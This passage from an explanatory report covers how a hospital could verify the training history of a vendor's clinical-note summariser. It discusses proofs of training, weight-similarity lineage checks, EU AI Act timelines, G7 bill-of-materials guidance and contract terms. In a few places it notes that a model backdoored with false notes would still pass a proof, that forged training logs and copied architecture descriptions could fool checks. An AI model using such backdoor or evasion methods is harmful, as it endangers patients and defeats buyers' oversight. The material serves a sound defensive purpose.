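Proving the 18-hour run would be impractical because it would take more than two years, even at the 1,000-fold overhead that Ge and colleagues reported for a model about 700 times smaller. The proof also would not show whether the notes were true. A model backdoored by the 300 false notes with the rare drug name would still have a valid proof.

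### Comparing weights to test descent

The firm says it built the summariser from a particular open model. The hospital can check this claim using only the two models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the two sets of weights should still be very similar.

One measure of this is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two lists of numbers follow the same pattern and close to 0 when they are unrelated:

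```
similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

Suppose three weights in the open model are 3, −1 and 2. If the same weights in the summariser are 3.1, −0.9 and 2.0, the similarity is 0.999. If they are −1, 2 and 2 in an unrelated model, the similarity is −0.09. With millions of weights, two unrelated models are extremely unlikely to have a high similarity by chance.

Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes a free tool, the Model Provenance Kit, that combines this measure with four others. The others include measures of small normalisation layers, which hardly change during fine-tuning, and of the relationships between the numbers that represent words. The tool runs on an ordinary processor and gives each pair of models a score from 0 to 1. It can also compare one model with stored fingerprints of about 150 base models.

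Cisco tested the tool on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, counting a score of 0.70 or more as a match.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairs classified correctly | 107 of 111 (96.4%) |
| Claimed matches that were correct (precision) | 98.1% |
| Related pairs found (recall) | 94.6% |
| Recall for fine-tuned and quantised models | 100% |

The percentages imply about three missed relatives and one false match. Cisco attributes the errors to extreme changes, such as compressing a 12-layer model to four layers. At a rate of one false match in 56, a search through 150 unrelated fingerprints would return two or three false matches. The real rate may be lower, because Cisco deliberately included difficult pairs. These results also come from Cisco, the developer.

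According to Help Net Security, the tool first compares the models' architecture descriptions and classifies pairs with identical specifications as related without loading the weights. A dishonest producer can copy a description, so the hospital should insist on comparing the weights even when the descriptions match.

A match would support the firm's claim about the open model, but it would not show which notes the firm used, how many passes it ran or whether someone planted a backdoor. If the firm had secretly released another company's fine-tuned version of the same open model, the comparison would still show a match.

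| Check | What success shows | Cost for the summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Full repetition | The recorded inputs produce these weights, if the digests match | About 150 GPU-hours and access to the notes |
| Five repeated segments | Those segments are close to what the platform recorded | About ten GPU-hours, several terabytes and access to the notes |
| Proof-of-learning | The producer's log is plausible, but known attacks can forge one | Similar to repeating segments |
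| Zero-knowledge proof | The whole calculation is correct | Probably years of computing |
| Weight comparison | The model probably descends from the named open model | A short job on an ordinary processor |

For this hospital, the weight comparison is worth running on every release. Repeating segments makes sense if the hospital has a specific reason to doubt the platform and can find an auditor permitted to read the notes.

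### What European law requires

*Article 11* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation. *Annex 4* calls for this to include data sheets on the training methods and datasets, covering where the data came from, how the provider obtained and selected it, and how people labelled and cleaned it. The annex also calls for test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

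The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Together with the dates for general-purpose models in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the current timetable is:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for providers of general-purpose models, with exceptions for some open-source models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine those providers |
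| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

The summariser may not count as high-risk, because the amended Act does not treat software as a safety component if it only assists users or saves time. It might still be a medical device in its own right, depending on what the firm says it is for. In that case the 2028 date would apply. Unless it is intended for public authorities, a high-risk system already on the market by that date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

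Technical standards could eventually require more precise records. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared by then, and the others were still in development.

### What the official guidance recommends

In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum contents for an AI bill of materials. The group includes CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and its counterparts in Germany, Italy, France, Canada, Britain and Japan. The list, which is not mandatory, includes digests of the model and its datasets, the data's origin, the model's predecessors and a signature by the bill's author.

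The signature covers the inventory, which may come from someone other than the company that made the model. Anyone writing the inventory without access to the model's files can enter the model's digest as unknown. A link to a model card is enough to cover the training. A firm could therefore follow the whole list without having recorded its training run.

In July, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated the general guidance for software inventories. It covers AI software but adds no AI-specific fields and creates no new requirements. CISA and its partners note that a signature shows an inventory is unchanged, but that checking its accuracy and completeness requires other methods. They also ask whoever writes an inventory to distinguish unknown information from withheld information. The hospital could use that distinction at its gate by asking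 a firm that is withholding a dataset digest to show it to an auditor.

| | AI Act, for high-risk systems | G7 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes, from the dates above | No |
| Description of the training data | Required | Recommended |
| Digests of the model and datasets | Not required | Recommended |
| Signatures | On test reports | On the inventory |
| A signed record of each pipeline step | Not required | Not included |

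If the hospital wants signed step records, it will have to ask for them in its contract. Foley recommends that buyers require an initial AIBOM and model history, updates whenever the vendor retrains the model, audit rights, and matching duties for subcontractors. If a vendor cannot disclose some details, an outside reviewer could examine them in confidence. Foley also warns that a vendor's own statements may be too hard to verify independently for use in litigation or a forensic investigation.

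For the summariser, the contract could list the records required for the five checks and name who must sign each one. The duties on subcontractors are particularly important, because the hospital has no contract with the GPU platform that signs the training record. The contract should also require the firm to keep the 400 shards and the checkpoints for an agreed period, since an auditor cannot repeat any part of the run without them.
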